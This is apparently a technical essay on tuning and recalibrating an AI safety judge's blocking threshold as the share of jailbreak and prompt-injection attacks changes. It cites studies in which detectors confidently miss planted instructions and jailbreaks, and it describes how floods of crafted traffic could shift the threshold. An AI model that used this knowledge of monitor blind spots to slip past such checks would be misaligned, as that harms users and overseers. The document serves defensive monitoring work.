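| 0.1% | 2.75 | 89.5% | 0.30% | 23% | 2,997 | 105 |
| 1% | 2.17 | 96.6% | 1.50% | 39% | 14,820 | 337 |
| 5% | 1.76 | 98.8% | 3.94% | 57% | 37,400 | 624 |

Precision rises even though the false-alarm rate grows 13-fold, because attacks now make up a much larger share of the traffic. Harmless users are affected only by the false-alarm rate, so when attacks are 5% of traffic, these users are 13 times as likely to be wrongly refused as on an ordinary day.

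The threshold moves by the logarithm of the change in odds:

new threshold = old threshold − ln(new odds of an attack ÷ old odds) ÷ 4.

The 4 is specific to this judge, whose two score distributions are 4 standard deviations apart. A tenfold rise in attacks lowers its threshold by about 0.58. A model's likelihood ratios stay valid when the class shares change, so the operator needs a new threshold but not a new model. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) builds its method on this fact.

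If the share of attacks rises from 0.1% to 1%, an operator whose judge gives calibrated probabilities can either convert them to the new share and keep the cut-off at 1.96%, or leave them calibrated for the old share and lower the cut-off to 0.20%. Doing both corrects for the same change twice, and the service would then block 5.6% of harmless requests instead of 1.5%.

### What a stale threshold costs

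If the operator does nothing, the judge keeps its catch rate and false-alarm rate, but the missed attacks multiply.

| Attack share | Daily cost at 2.75 | Daily cost at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,260 | 8,260 |
| 1% | 55,700 | 31,700 |
| 5% | 266,000 | 68,600 |

If the share of attacks changes and the threshold stays the same, the service is in effect weighing missed attacks against wrongful refusals differently. A threshold of 2.75 is best at a 1% share only if a missed attack is 5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and at a 5% share only if a missed attack is slightly less bad than a wrongful refusal. An operator who thought last week that a missed attack was 50 times as bad has no reason to accept either ratio today.

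### Rules that agreed before the rise

Any of four rules could have led the operator to a threshold of 2.75 on an ordinary day: a cost ratio of 50, a false-alarm ceiling of 0.30%, a precision target of 23%, or a limit of 3,892 flags a day. When the share of attacks rises to 1%, each rule leads to a different threshold.

| Rule | New threshold | Catch rate | Harmless requests blocked | Flag precision | Daily cost |
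|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 2.17 | 96.6% | 14,820 | 39% | 31,700 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.30% | 2.75 | 89.5% | 2,970 | 75% | 55,700 |
| Flag precision of 23% | 1.83 | 98.5% | 33,000 | 23% | 40,600 |
| 3,892 flags a day | 4.28 | 39% | 9 | 99.8% | 306,000 |

The capacity rule does worst because it raises the threshold when attacks increase. It misses about 6,100 attacks a day, compared with 105 before the increase in attacks. The precision rule lowers the threshold, as it should, but too far, because each extra attack allows more than three extra false alarms, whether or not catching more attacks justifies them.

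For automatic refusals, the expected-cost rule is the best of the four because only it weighs the extra attacks caught against the extra people refused. A false-alarm ceiling works better as a limit on that rule than as a substitute for it. If the operator has promised never to block more than 1% of harmless requests, the threshold can't go below 2.33. Keeping that promise adds about 6% to the daily cost when attacks are 1% of requests. At a 5% share, it almost doubles the cost, and the operator would have to decide whether the promise was meant for such days.

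Capacity limits still suit human review, and precision targets account suspensions, but a review queue shouldn't determine what the service blocks. In the last row of the table, almost all the requests reviewers read would be attacks. The service could block those automatically and give the reviewers borderline cases instead.

For the rarest and worst harms, I would not raise the threshold when the share of attacks seems to fall, because there are too few cases to estimate that share reliably.

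Bista and colleagues set a false-alarm limit for each action in their email system. At most 10% of legitimate emails should reach an analyst or any stricter step, at most 1% a specialist or any stricter step, and at most 0.5% an automatic block that staff can reverse. These limits stay the same however many attacks arrive, which makes the system predictable for harmless senders but gives it the weakness shown in the second row of the table.

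The rule for setting the threshold also affects how an operator should compare judges. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that accuracy is the right measure if the threshold stays fixed, the Brier score if the threshold follows the costs of errors, and the area under the ROC curve if the fraction of cases flagged follows those costs.

### Updating the threshold

**How often to check the flag rate.** The imaginary service receives about 41,700 requests an hour and normally flags 162 of them, give or take 13. If attacks rise to 1%, it flags about 500, so one hour is enough to notice the change. If attacks only double, it flags about 199, which could take a few hours to distinguish from chance. Traffic varies with the time of day, so each hour should be compared with the same hour in earlier weeks. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of when decision models should decline to answer, recommends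 testing whether the mix of predicted labels has changed and also running a CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from the expected rate over time and can therefore catch a slow rise that no single hour would reveal.

**What to count.** The operator should keep counting requests that score 2.75 or more, even after the block threshold has moved. Otherwise the estimated attack share can keep rising when the true share hasn't changed. Suppose attacks rise to 1% and the service correctly lowers its threshold to 2.17, so that it now flags 2.4% of requests. If the software still assumes the error rates for 2.75, it estimates the attack share at 2.4% and lowers the threshold again, which produces more flags and an even higher estimate.

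Alsulaimawi's method has a similar loop, because it uses the current estimate of the share to calculate the probabilities behind the next estimate. As safeguards, it adds a signal that doesn't depend on the threshold and a limit on how far the estimate can move in one step. In a test where the share of rare cases jumped from 3% to 12% and then slowly declined, the estimate caught up with the jump after about 30 to 50 cases.

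The settings in that test wouldn't suit rare attacks, though. The step limit was 2 percentage points, which is 20 times the imaginary service's attack share. The independent signal was the fraction of the last 100 cases with a likelihood ratio above 1. On an ordinary day at the imaginary service, that fraction averages 2.4%, although only 0.1% of requests are attacks.

*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) treats continuous tracking without labels as a problem of minimizing regret, the extra loss compared with a benchmark method given more information. In *Online Label Shift* (2023), Baby, Garg and colleagues achieved the best possible rate of regret without knowing in advance how fast the shares would drift, and often gained 1% to 3% in accuracy. Accuracy is not very informative when attacks are rare, so an operator would have to measure how much the method reduces the harm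 from missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests.

Before moving the threshold in response to a rise in flags, someone should label about 50 of the new flags to check whether attacks caused it. If attacks really have risen to 1%, about 38 of the 50 will be attacks. If harmless traffic has changed and caused all the extra flags, only about 4 will be attacks, and a lower threshold would make things worse.

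**Uncertainty about the share.** *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* describes the unknown share in deployment with a probability distribution. The operator needs only the average of that distribution to choose a threshold, because the expected cost at any threshold changes linearly with the share. If 0.1% and 1% seem equally likely, the operator should set the threshold for a share of 0.55%, which is 2.32. The expected daily cost is then about 22,900, compared with 32,000 for staying at 2.75 and 24,200 for going straight to 2.17.

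Moderate errors are cheap. When the true share is 1%, setting the threshold for 0.5% or 2% adds about 7% to the cost.

The operator can use the same arithmetic to work out how sure to be before acting. If attacks have a 1% share, each hour at the old threshold does as much harm as about 1,000 extra wrongful refusals. If the wave isn't real, each hour at 2.17 does as much harm as about 350. When those are the only two options, the operator should lower the threshold as soon as the chance of a real wave exceeds 26%, rather than wait for 95% confidence.

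**Limits on each step.** Limiting how far the estimated odds of an attack can move in each step protects the service from a broken estimate. The limit should apply to the odds because a limit in percentage points is too loose when attacks are rare. If the operator lets the estimated odds change at most fourfold an hour, the threshold moves by at most 0.35 in that time. If a bug then raises the estimated share of attacks to half of all requests, the service blocks 0.8% of harmless requests in the first hour, compared with 15% without the limit. During a real tenfold rise, the threshold takes two hours to reach its new level, and the delay does about as much harm as 160 wrongful refusals.

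The threshold also needs a lower limit, such as 2.33, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%. It needs an upper limit because the estimated attack share could be zero after a quiet week, and the formula would then set the threshold so high that the service blocked nothing. Assuming a share of at least 0.02% keeps the threshold at or below 3.15. Fixed limits also give attackers less to gain from a moving threshold.

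The operator can test a lower threshold without enforcing it by logging what it would have blocked, then labeling a sample of the requests that fall between the old and new thresholds. This test doesn't require an estimate of the share of attacks. At a cost ratio of 50, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if more than 1.96% of those requests are attacks, or at least 10 in a sample of 500. The sample should contain about 29 attacks if the share has risen to 1%, compared with about 3 on an ordinary day. Even if the sample passes this test, another threshold might be better, because the result is an average over the whole band. The operator should therefore also check the requests just above the new threshold.

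The trial should use recorded scores, because a judge may give the same item a different score when run again. When Iqbal and colleagues ran Jev four times on the same items, it gave the same answer at least 96% of the time, but identical probabilities for only 19% to 87% of items, depending on the dataset.

A long trial during a wave of attacks delays the change of threshold. The operator can avoid this by testing thresholds for attack shares of 1% and 5% on quiet days, using the logs to count how many harmless requests each would block. Someone can then approve a switch within minutes. These tests go out of date if the judge's model or prompt changes. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new version, scoring at least 1,000 fresh legitimate examples with it, and recalculating the threshold before putting it into use. They advise human review of everything until the operator has collected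 those examples.

Coarse scores will make some planned threshold changes impossible. In the same email study, Claude's threshold was identical for false-alarm targets of 1% and 5%, and GPT-4o's was identical for every target tested from 0.1% to 1%.

### When the wave ends

A lowered threshold becomes stale when attacks fall back to 0.1%. Leaving it at 2.17 costs about 16,600 a day, twice the cost at 2.75, and leaving it at 1.76 costs about 40,000 a day, nearly five times the cost at 2.75. Almost all of that cost falls on harmless users, and it is harder to notice than missed attacks because people who are wrongly refused may just leave.

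If the operator smooths the estimated share of attacks directly, the estimate adjusts more slowly to a fall than to a rise. Suppose the operator updates the estimate every hour by moving it 5% of the way towards the latest figure. When the share jumps from 0.1% to 1%, the estimate comes within a factor of two of the true share after 12 hours. When the share falls back to 0.1%, this takes 43 hours. The operator should instead smooth the logarithm of the odds, because a threshold depends on ratios and this makes the two delays equal.

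By the same 26% rule, the operator should keep the threshold at 2.17 while the chance that the wave is still going on exceeds 26%, and return it to 2.75 when the chance falls below that. Attackers may pause and come back, which is a reason to look at a full day or more of quiet traffic before deciding, but not to keep the emergency setting indefinitely. A simple safeguard is to give every lowered threshold an expiry date, so that someone has to renew it.

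### Separate thresholds for parts of the traffic

The share of attacks usually differs between products, account types and harm categories. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision separately wherever base rates differ, for example by the action a caller requests.

Suppose that new accounts send 10% of the imaginary service's requests and 80% of its attacks.

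| | Requests per day | Attacks per day | Attack share | Best threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 100,000 | 800 | 0.8% | 2.23 | 96.2% | 1.30% |
| Established accounts | 900,000 | 200 | 0.02% | 3.12 | 80.9% | 0.09% |

With two thresholds, the service misses 69 attacks a day instead of 105, and blocks about 2,090 harmless requests instead of 2,997. Changing a single threshold could not reduce both kinds of mistake. Using two thresholds also lowers the daily cost by a third, from 8,260 to about 5,520.

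Published results are less encouraging. In *SHIFT-JEV*, using a separate threshold for each population added little because the threshold for shifted data was rarely stricter than the ordinary one. Applying the stricter of the two to all inputs broke the error limit least often, although this finding was post hoc. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports more success with separate thresholds for different roles in an AI agent's tool calls. These thresholds kept violations between 0.5% and 1.0% through nine stages of gradual shift. The methods in both studies were designed to stay under an error limit, not to minimize cost, so neither study measures the kind of gain in the example.

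Small segments also have few attacks from which to estimate the attack share. One remedy is to start each segment's estimate at the service-wide share and adjust it as the segment's own data comes in. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) gives a way to combine prior expectations with streaming data.

Even if the gain is real, the two-threshold policy may be unfair, because a harmless request from a new account is almost 15 times as likely to be blocked as one from an established account. In its defence, a single threshold is unequal too. With one threshold at 2.75, a borderline request has a 14% chance of being an attack if it comes from a new account and a 0.4% chance if it comes from an established one, yet the service treats them the same. When attack shares differ, an imperfect judge like this one can't give both groups the same false-alarm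 rate and the same probability cut-off, so the operator has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

I think whether a segment should have its own threshold depends on what defines it. Separate thresholds for products are easy to defend, because everyone using a product is treated the same. An account's own record is also a reasonable basis. Language and country are bad ones, because people can't easily change them and the judge may score equally harmless requests differently in some languages, so a difference in flags may not reflect a difference in attacks.

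A harder problem is that a new user who has done nothing wrong gets more refusals because of what strangers did. This happens under any rule that uses the attack share, including a single threshold for everybody, where a wave of attacks raises the refusal rate for every user. Separate thresholds for each segment limit how many people are affected. If all the extra attacks come through one product, its harmless users still get more refusals, but people using the other products see no change.

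The operator can reduce the harm to legitimate users with new accounts by capping the false-alarm rate for those accounts at 0.6%, twice the original rate. This cap keeps about four-fifths of the gain. A milder response than refusal, such as a second judge or a request to verify the account, reduces the harm further. New accounts should also be able to leave the segment after a short period of ordinary use.

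Segments often overlap. For example, a new account may also be using a risky product. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends statistical guarantees to overlapping groups and applies them to predictions of reoffending across race and sex.

### What conformal and online methods guarantee

Conformal methods are designed to keep an error rate under a limit without assuming any particular shape for the score distribution. Whether that limit still holds after the share of attacks changes depends on which error rate it covers.

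Conformal calibration on harmless requests, as in the email study, limits the false-alarm rate. The calculation uses no attacks, so the guarantee holds however much their share rises. But the threshold also stays at 2.75, which is now wrong for the operator's costs. At a 1% share, the service pays 55,700 a day instead of 31,700.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalized the method to other losses, including the miss rate. Applied to a safety judge, the rule is to take the highest threshold at which

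(missed attacks + 1) ÷ (known attacks + 1) ≤ the ceiling on the miss rate.

If the threshold is set to catch all 99 known attacks, the miss rate on the next attack is at most 1% on average over possible samples. The bound Jawad and colleagues used requires 230 attacks for the same ceiling, because it holds with 90% confidence for the particular threshold chosen.

The method assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the loss never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious. The miss rate satisfies the second assumption, but flag precision can go up or down as the threshold moves. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail by almost any amount when the second assumption doesn't hold. The 2026 extension covers one minus precision, provided that the procedure for choosing the threshold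 is stable when the data change slightly.

A guarantee on a loss that mixes attacks and harmless requests, such as the expected cost, no longer holds when the attack share changes. An operator who knows the new share can restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration set. If attacks rise from 0.1% to 1% of requests, each attack in the set counts 10 times and each harmless request 0.99 times. The guarantee then depends on an accurate estimate of the new share.

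Some limits are out of reach without heavy blocking. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum fraction of cases that any system must hold back to meet a limit on errors among those it lets through. For a safety judge, it is

(attack share − limit) ÷ (1 − limit).

Suppose a service allows attacks to make up at most 0.1% of the traffic it passes. If 0.1% of incoming requests are attacks, it can pass everything. If the share rises to 5%, even a perfect judge would have to block 4.9% of requests.

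If the harmless requests themselves change, the false-alarm guarantee weakens too. Bista and colleagues show that the limit on the false-alarm rate can rise by as much as the distance between the old and new distributions, so a difference of one percentage point could double a 1% rate. When they calibrated a small classifier on legitimate emails from one source and tested it on those from another, its false-alarm rate was 2.1% instead of 1%.

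**Online adjustment** drops the assumption that the traffic stays the same. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the method's working error level after every case:

new level = old level + step size × (target error rate − error),

where the error is 1 if the last decision was wrong and 0 otherwise. After a mistake the threshold becomes more cautious about repeating it, and after each correct decision it relaxes slightly. Over time the average error rate approaches the target for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary has chosen. In tests on stock prices, a fixed method failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target.

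The main obstacle for a safety judge is that the method needs feedback on whether each decision was right. Operators rarely find out about missed attacks, but they could use the method to control the false-alarm rate if they had a steady stream of requests that reviewers had confirmed as harmless. With a target rate of 0.30% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the method guarantees an average false-alarm rate within 0.1 percentage points of the target only after about 200,000 of these requests. That step size is also far too large for such a low target. A single false alarm would push the working level below zero, and the judge would then flag none of the next 130 or so confirmed-harmless requests.

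A long-run average is a weak guarantee, because a service that blocked every request in a run of 3 out of every 1,000 and allowed all the others would have a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.30%. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tried to improve behaviour over shorter periods by giving more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one. They prove that the long-run guarantee comes entirely from the online update and holds for any weights. In tests on small language models, the weighting did not consistently beat a simple window of recent prompts of well-chosen length. DtACI, a method from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) that doesn't need to know the size of the shift in advance, did as well or better in most settings.

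Holding the average false-alarm rate too close to its target can also do harm when nothing has changed. Suppose a threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.30%. Among a million harmless requests, the number of false alarms will still typically differ from 3,000 by about 55 by chance. A method that has to stay closer than that must move a correct threshold to offset chance variation. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that limits add nothing to the rate at which errors accumulate on stable data if they tighten no faster than chance variation shrinks, which is one divided by the square root of the number of cases. Limits that tighten faster force repeated departures from the best threshold. The paper's method uses the ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only when the long-run limit is about to be broken.

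Online adjustment fails more often under large, sudden changes than under gradual ones. In Kotte's tests, it cut the violation rate from 60% to 4% under a gradual shift over time. When Kotte moved models to a different dataset where their basic error rate was above the target, a fixed threshold broke the limit in 14 of 16 cases, and so did online adjustment at all seven step sizes tested. A monitor with access to the truth about every item, including those the system had held back, approved none of the 16 cases. Withholding approval could be more useful to an operator than a new threshold, because it shows when the judge can't do the job at any setting.

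In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, online recalibration roughly halved violations compared with fixed thresholds when the detector was very noisy, but the original guarantee didn't carry over to a new set of tools. *Taming Variability* (2025) used conformal risk control to choose the threshold on a language-model judge's score, instead of fixed thresholds between 0.80 and 0.99, which have no guarantee.

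When only the share of attacks changes, the expected-cost formula is still the way to set the threshold, because it gives the new value directly from an estimate of the share. Conformal calibration is most useful for setting a minimum threshold when the operator has promised to limit false alarms, since the operator can test that promise with harmless requests alone.

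## When the attacks or the ordinary traffic change in kind

A rise in flags can come from more attacks, different attacks, or different harmless traffic. The formula for moving the threshold suits only the first case, where just the share of attacks changes.

Suppose users of the imaginary service start asking about more sensitive subjects. The false-alarm rate drifts from 0.30% to 0.40%, while attacks stay at 0.1% of requests. The service now flags 4,891 requests a day instead of 3,892. The Rogan-Gladen correction, still using the old false-alarm rate, gives an attack share of

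(0.489% − 0.30%) ÷ (89.5% − 0.30%) = 0.21%.

An operator who believed this would lower the threshold from 2.75 to 2.56 and refuse harmless people even more often. If anything, the threshold should go up a little, because a score near 2.75 is now weaker evidence of an attack.

### Estimating the share at two thresholds

The operator can repeat the calculation at a second, higher threshold without changing what the service blocks. If only the share has changed, the two estimates agree. In this example, no harmless scores have moved above 3.50, so the number of requests above that score is unchanged and the estimate there is still 0.1%.

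The table compares three explanations for the same 4,891 flags. In the last row, about 4,450 attacks of a new kind arrive each day on top of the usual 1,000. The new attacks have an average score of 2, halfway between the averages for harmless requests and the usual attacks.

| What happened | True attack share | Requests at 3.50 or more | Estimate at 2.75 | Estimate at 3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
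| Ordinary day (3,892 flags) | 0.10% | 924 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| More of the same attacks | 0.21% | 1,698 | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Different harmless traffic | 0.10% | 924 | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| New, lower-scoring attacks | 0.55% | 1,220 | 0.21% | 0.14% |

One day of traffic is enough for this test, because the count above 3.50 varies by only about 30 by chance. But the estimates disagree in both of the last two rows, so disagreement alone doesn't show whether the attacks or the harmless requests have changed. Reviewers can find out by labeling a random sample of 200 of the day's flags. They would find about 37 attacks if harmless traffic had changed, and about 78 if either kind of attack had caused the rise.

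The last row is the most dangerous case, because the judge misses about 3,550 attacks a day and both estimates are far below the true share. The flags would not reveal new attacks that score like ordinary requests, which is one reason for the random checks of passed traffic described earlier.

The test still works after some drift at the top of the scale. If every harmless score rose by about 0.1, the false-alarm rate at 2.75 would again be 0.40%, and the estimate at 3.50 would be 0.11%. The test fails when new harmless requests, such as crime fiction might be, get the same scores as attacks. Both estimates then rise together, and the operator needs labels to see that the attack share hasn't changed.

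### Comparing whole score distributions

The same idea applies to the full range of scores. When attacks of a familiar kind increase, the extra requests should score like known attacks, with about 69% at 3.50 or more, 20% between 2.75 and 3.50, and 11% below 2.75. In the drift example, all the extra flags fall in the middle band. The comparison works best at high scores, because at lower scores chance variation among hundreds of thousands of harmless requests hides a few hundred attacks.

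A general test for whether inputs have changed is less useful. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish the attacks in a detector's original benchmark from three other sets of attacks. It separated each set from the benchmark almost perfectly, including one that the detectors handled well. An alarm based on such a test would go off for harmless and dangerous changes alike.

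### How far error rates move with content

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested detectors on text from sources that were not in their training data. The detectors were simple classifiers that used a language model's internal activity as input, and the data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The area under the ROC curve was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn.

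At one fixed threshold, false-alarm rates on the five entirely harmless datasets ranged from 0.4% for a set of everyday instructions to 17.4% for company emails. A service that added an email feature could therefore flag much more traffic with no increase in attacks.

Catch rates vary just as much between kinds of attack. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but 28.9% of jailbreaks. If a service's attacks went from 80% plainly harmful requests and 20% jailbreaks to the reverse, the guard's overall catch rate would fall from about 84% to 43%, although neither kind of attack had changed. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps between subject areas. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of unsafe examples about cybersecurity and 29% of those about writing code. The examples were synthetic, so the gaps on live traffic may differ.

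These gaps are much larger than the differences in test accuracy between clinics where disease is common and clinics where it is rare. An operator should measure error rates separately for each major type of traffic and recalculate the overall rates when the mix changes.

### Confident misses

Biswas tested three released prompt-injection detectors, one from the security company ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, then kept that threshold on other data.

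| Share of attacks missed | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (larger) | Prompt-Guard-2 (smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts (original benchmark) | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful content planted in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Planted instructions that change the model's task | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The false-alarm rates didn't stay at 1% either. ProtectAI's detector flagged 40% of the harmless documents, so it was more likely to flag a harmless document than one with planted harmful content.

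The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of being harmless between 0.99 and 1.00. This is partly because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack must have had a very low score. But the missed attacks typically scored well below those thresholds, so sending only uncertain cases to human reviewers would have caught few of them.

Biswas ran the planted instructions against two small language models, and about two in five worked. The detectors had missed between 53% and 98% of those that worked. For the two larger detectors, missed attacks succeeded about as often as caught ones, so an operator can't assume that the attacks a judge misses are less dangerous than the ones it catches.

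#### Why the usual calibration measure hides this

On a test of harmful content planted in documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an expected calibration error of 0.91 on the attacks alone but 0.06 over all items. The overall error looks good because attacks made up only 60 of the 838 items, and an error of 0.91 on them adds about 0.065 to an average over all items.

Missed attacks add less to the pooled error when attacks are rarer. Biswas proves that m confidently missed attacks among N items can add at most m ÷ N to that error. If the imaginary judge gave its 105 daily misses an attack probability of zero, they would add about 0.0001, however much damage they did.

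The attack-only figure also needs careful interpretation, because it measures how far the scores of attacks fall short of 100%, and even a perfectly calibrated judge should give many attacks a low probability when attacks are rare. A calibrated version of the imaginary judge would have an attack-only error of about 0.4 at an attack share of 0.1%. The 0.91 is therefore partly a sign of poor separation between attacks and harmless documents. The miss rate at the actual threshold, measured for each kind of attack, is easier to interpret than either calibration figure.

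#### When a lower threshold helps

If missed attacks score like harmless requests, a lower threshold catches very few of them. Suppose a new kind of attack has the same scores as harmless traffic on the imaginary service. Lowering the threshold from 2.75 to 2.00 would catch 2.3% of these attacks instead of 0.3%, and would block almost 20,000 more harmless requests a day. To catch half of these attacks, the service would also have to block half of its harmless requests.

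Biswas found nearly this situation with planted instructions. Even after Biswas reset each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents themselves, the detectors missed between 68% and 100% of the attacks, and no choice of threshold could fix them.

The attacks in the last row of the earlier table score lower than the usual attacks but higher than most harmless requests. Lowering the threshold to 2.00 would catch 50% of them instead of 23%, which is worthwhile at a cost ratio of 50.

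Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model used as a judge, came closer to this second case. At its old threshold, it missed 80.5% of the planted instructions that changed the model's task. But the area under its ROC curve was 0.91, and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so there was room to lower the threshold. An operator would still have to measure how many more attacks that caught.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

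*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on ten months of dated prompts from 2023, with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. The detector, trained on the first month, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining prevented most of this decline. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks without retraining and 99.7% with weekly retraining. The detector did equally well whether the weekly labels came from people or from its own verdicts on the previous week's traffic, because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for those verdicts to be almost always right.

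Self-labelling worked less well when the detector started with only one week of human labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly on its own labels and 95.6% when retrained monthly. With human labels, it caught 99.8% on either schedule. For one lighter version of the detector, retraining on its own labels was worse than not retraining at all.

The conditions were also favorable. Most of the jailbreaks came from a public website and were chosen according to users' votes, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers weren't trying to get around this particular detector. When the researchers added two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other.

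A second signal did better on those. It was based on whether a suspicious prompt made a language model give harmful answers, rather than on the prompt's wording, and it caught 51% and 79%. On the familiar jailbreaks it was less accurate than the retrained detector. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new threats for analysts to examine and add to the training data.

### When attackers respond to the threshold

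The expected-cost rule takes the attack share as given. But people may stop attacking a service that catches them and return when it becomes lenient, so the share is partly a result of the threshold.

Economists study this with inspection games. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a version in which citizens choose whether to offend and inspectors choose whether to inspect. An inspection costs k and earns a reward r if it finds an offence. If a fraction x of citizens offend, an inspection earns xr − k on average. This is positive when x is above k ÷ r and negative when x is below it, so the equilibrium is at x = k ÷ r. If checking a request costs 1 and catching an attack is worth 50, the equilibrium share of attacks is 2%.

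The penalty for offending doesn't appear in this result. Doubling it halves the rate of inspection needed to deter people, but inspectors then inspect less and the rate of offending stays the same. Outside equilibrium, the two rates rise and fall in cycles, each responding to the other.

Ishikawa and Fontanari show that penalties matter again in finite populations, where chance can eliminate offending altogether. Elimination was more likely when penalties were either high or only slightly larger than the gain from offending, and least likely when they were in between. In their model, offending can't return once it has died out. A public service keeps getting new users, so the result gives little reason to expect attacks to disappear for good.

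#### The value of a commitment

A threshold that follows the estimated attack share could itself create such cycles. When attackers leave, the estimate falls and the threshold rises, which makes attacking worthwhile again.

Suppose each attacker on the imaginary service gains 92 if an attack passes and loses 8 if the judge catches it. An attacker can expect a net gain only while the catch rate is below 92%. A threshold of 2.75 catches 89.5% of attacks, so the attacks continue. A threshold of 2.59 would catch just over 92%.

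| Threshold | Daily cost if attackers don't respond | Daily cost if they all leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 8,260 | (they stay) |
| 2.59 | 8,760 | 4,800 |

The ordinary rule gives a threshold of 2.75, but if the attackers respond, 2.59 leads to a much lower loss. This reduction lasts only if the operator keeps the threshold at 2.59 after the attacks stop. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, make the same point about an employer who inspects workers. If the employer can commit to inspecting slightly more often than the break-even rate, the workers do their jobs and the employer is better off.

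A detector can also make things worse. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* finds that a detector benefits a firm only if its catch rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on what hackers gain and lose. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, show how a weaker detector can increase hacking. The firm investigates unflagged users less because they seem safer, so hackers who expect to escape a flag hack more. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, find that a detector never leaves the firm worse off if the firm chooses the right point on the ROC curve.

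That point is hard to find. *Configuration of Detection Software* compares the two approaches and concludes that ignoring attackers' reactions often makes a detector too strict or too lenient. It also concedes that attackers' gains and losses are harder to estimate than the probability of fraud. Van Binsbergen and Marx reply that a firm can often keep the ordinary cost calculation if it treats the probability of fraud as a response to its own choice. For a safety judge, that means recording how the attack share changed after earlier threshold changes, then using the predicted share at each threshold in the same calculation. A prudent operator with only a few past changes to learn from would use this to decide how far the threshold may rise in quiet periods, not to predict exactly when attackers will leave.

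### Traffic meant to move the threshold

If the threshold adjusts to the traffic, someone can try to manipulate the threshold by sending many requests of one kind. Obvious attacks could lower it until the service refuses many ordinary users, perhaps leading the operator to switch the judge off. Someone could also raise the threshold by sending innocuous requests, which would make attacks seem rarer.

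The fixed limits suggested earlier, 2.33 and 3.15, keep the damage small. Even at the upper limit, the imaginary service would miss about 198 attacks on an ordinary day instead of 105.

The operator can also limit how much each account contributes to the estimate, so that ten busy accounts can't outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. This limit is weaker against attackers with many accounts, like the laboratories that used 24,000 to copy Claude. The operator should leave requests from a suspected flood out of the calculation. Refusing them harms no real user, so they shouldn't count as harmless traffic that justifies a higher threshold.

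Raising the threshold deserves more caution than lowering it within the limits, because the operator may never discover the attacks that are missed as a result. An operator could require a person to review labelled requests before approving any increase. Retraining the judge on its own labels deserves the same caution, since a flood of requests that it labels wrongly would become training data.

### Retraining, second signals and action on accounts

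The threshold formula is enough when estimates at two thresholds agree and labeled examples show that the attacks are familiar. If harmless traffic has changed, the operator should measure the new false-alarm rate and refit the map from score to probability before moving the threshold. If one feature caused the change, that feature may need its own threshold.

Retraining the judge makes sense when reviewers find attacks that it ranks too low and can collect enough examples to train it on. In the meantime, the operator can lower the threshold if those attacks still score above most harmless requests. The retrained judge will need a new threshold.

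If the missed attacks score no higher than harmless requests, the service needs a second signal at once, because collecting examples takes time. A judge that reads the main model's reply can catch some attacks whose requests look harmless. The second signal should fail on different requests from the first judge, because one that misses the same attacks adds running costs and false alarms but little protection.

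Action on accounts, such as suspension, suits attackers who keep trying because it gives refused attacks consequences. Without consequences, no catch rate below 100% will deter anyone. At a catch rate of 89.5%, an attacker whose attempts each had an independent chance of success would get through about once in every 10 tries.

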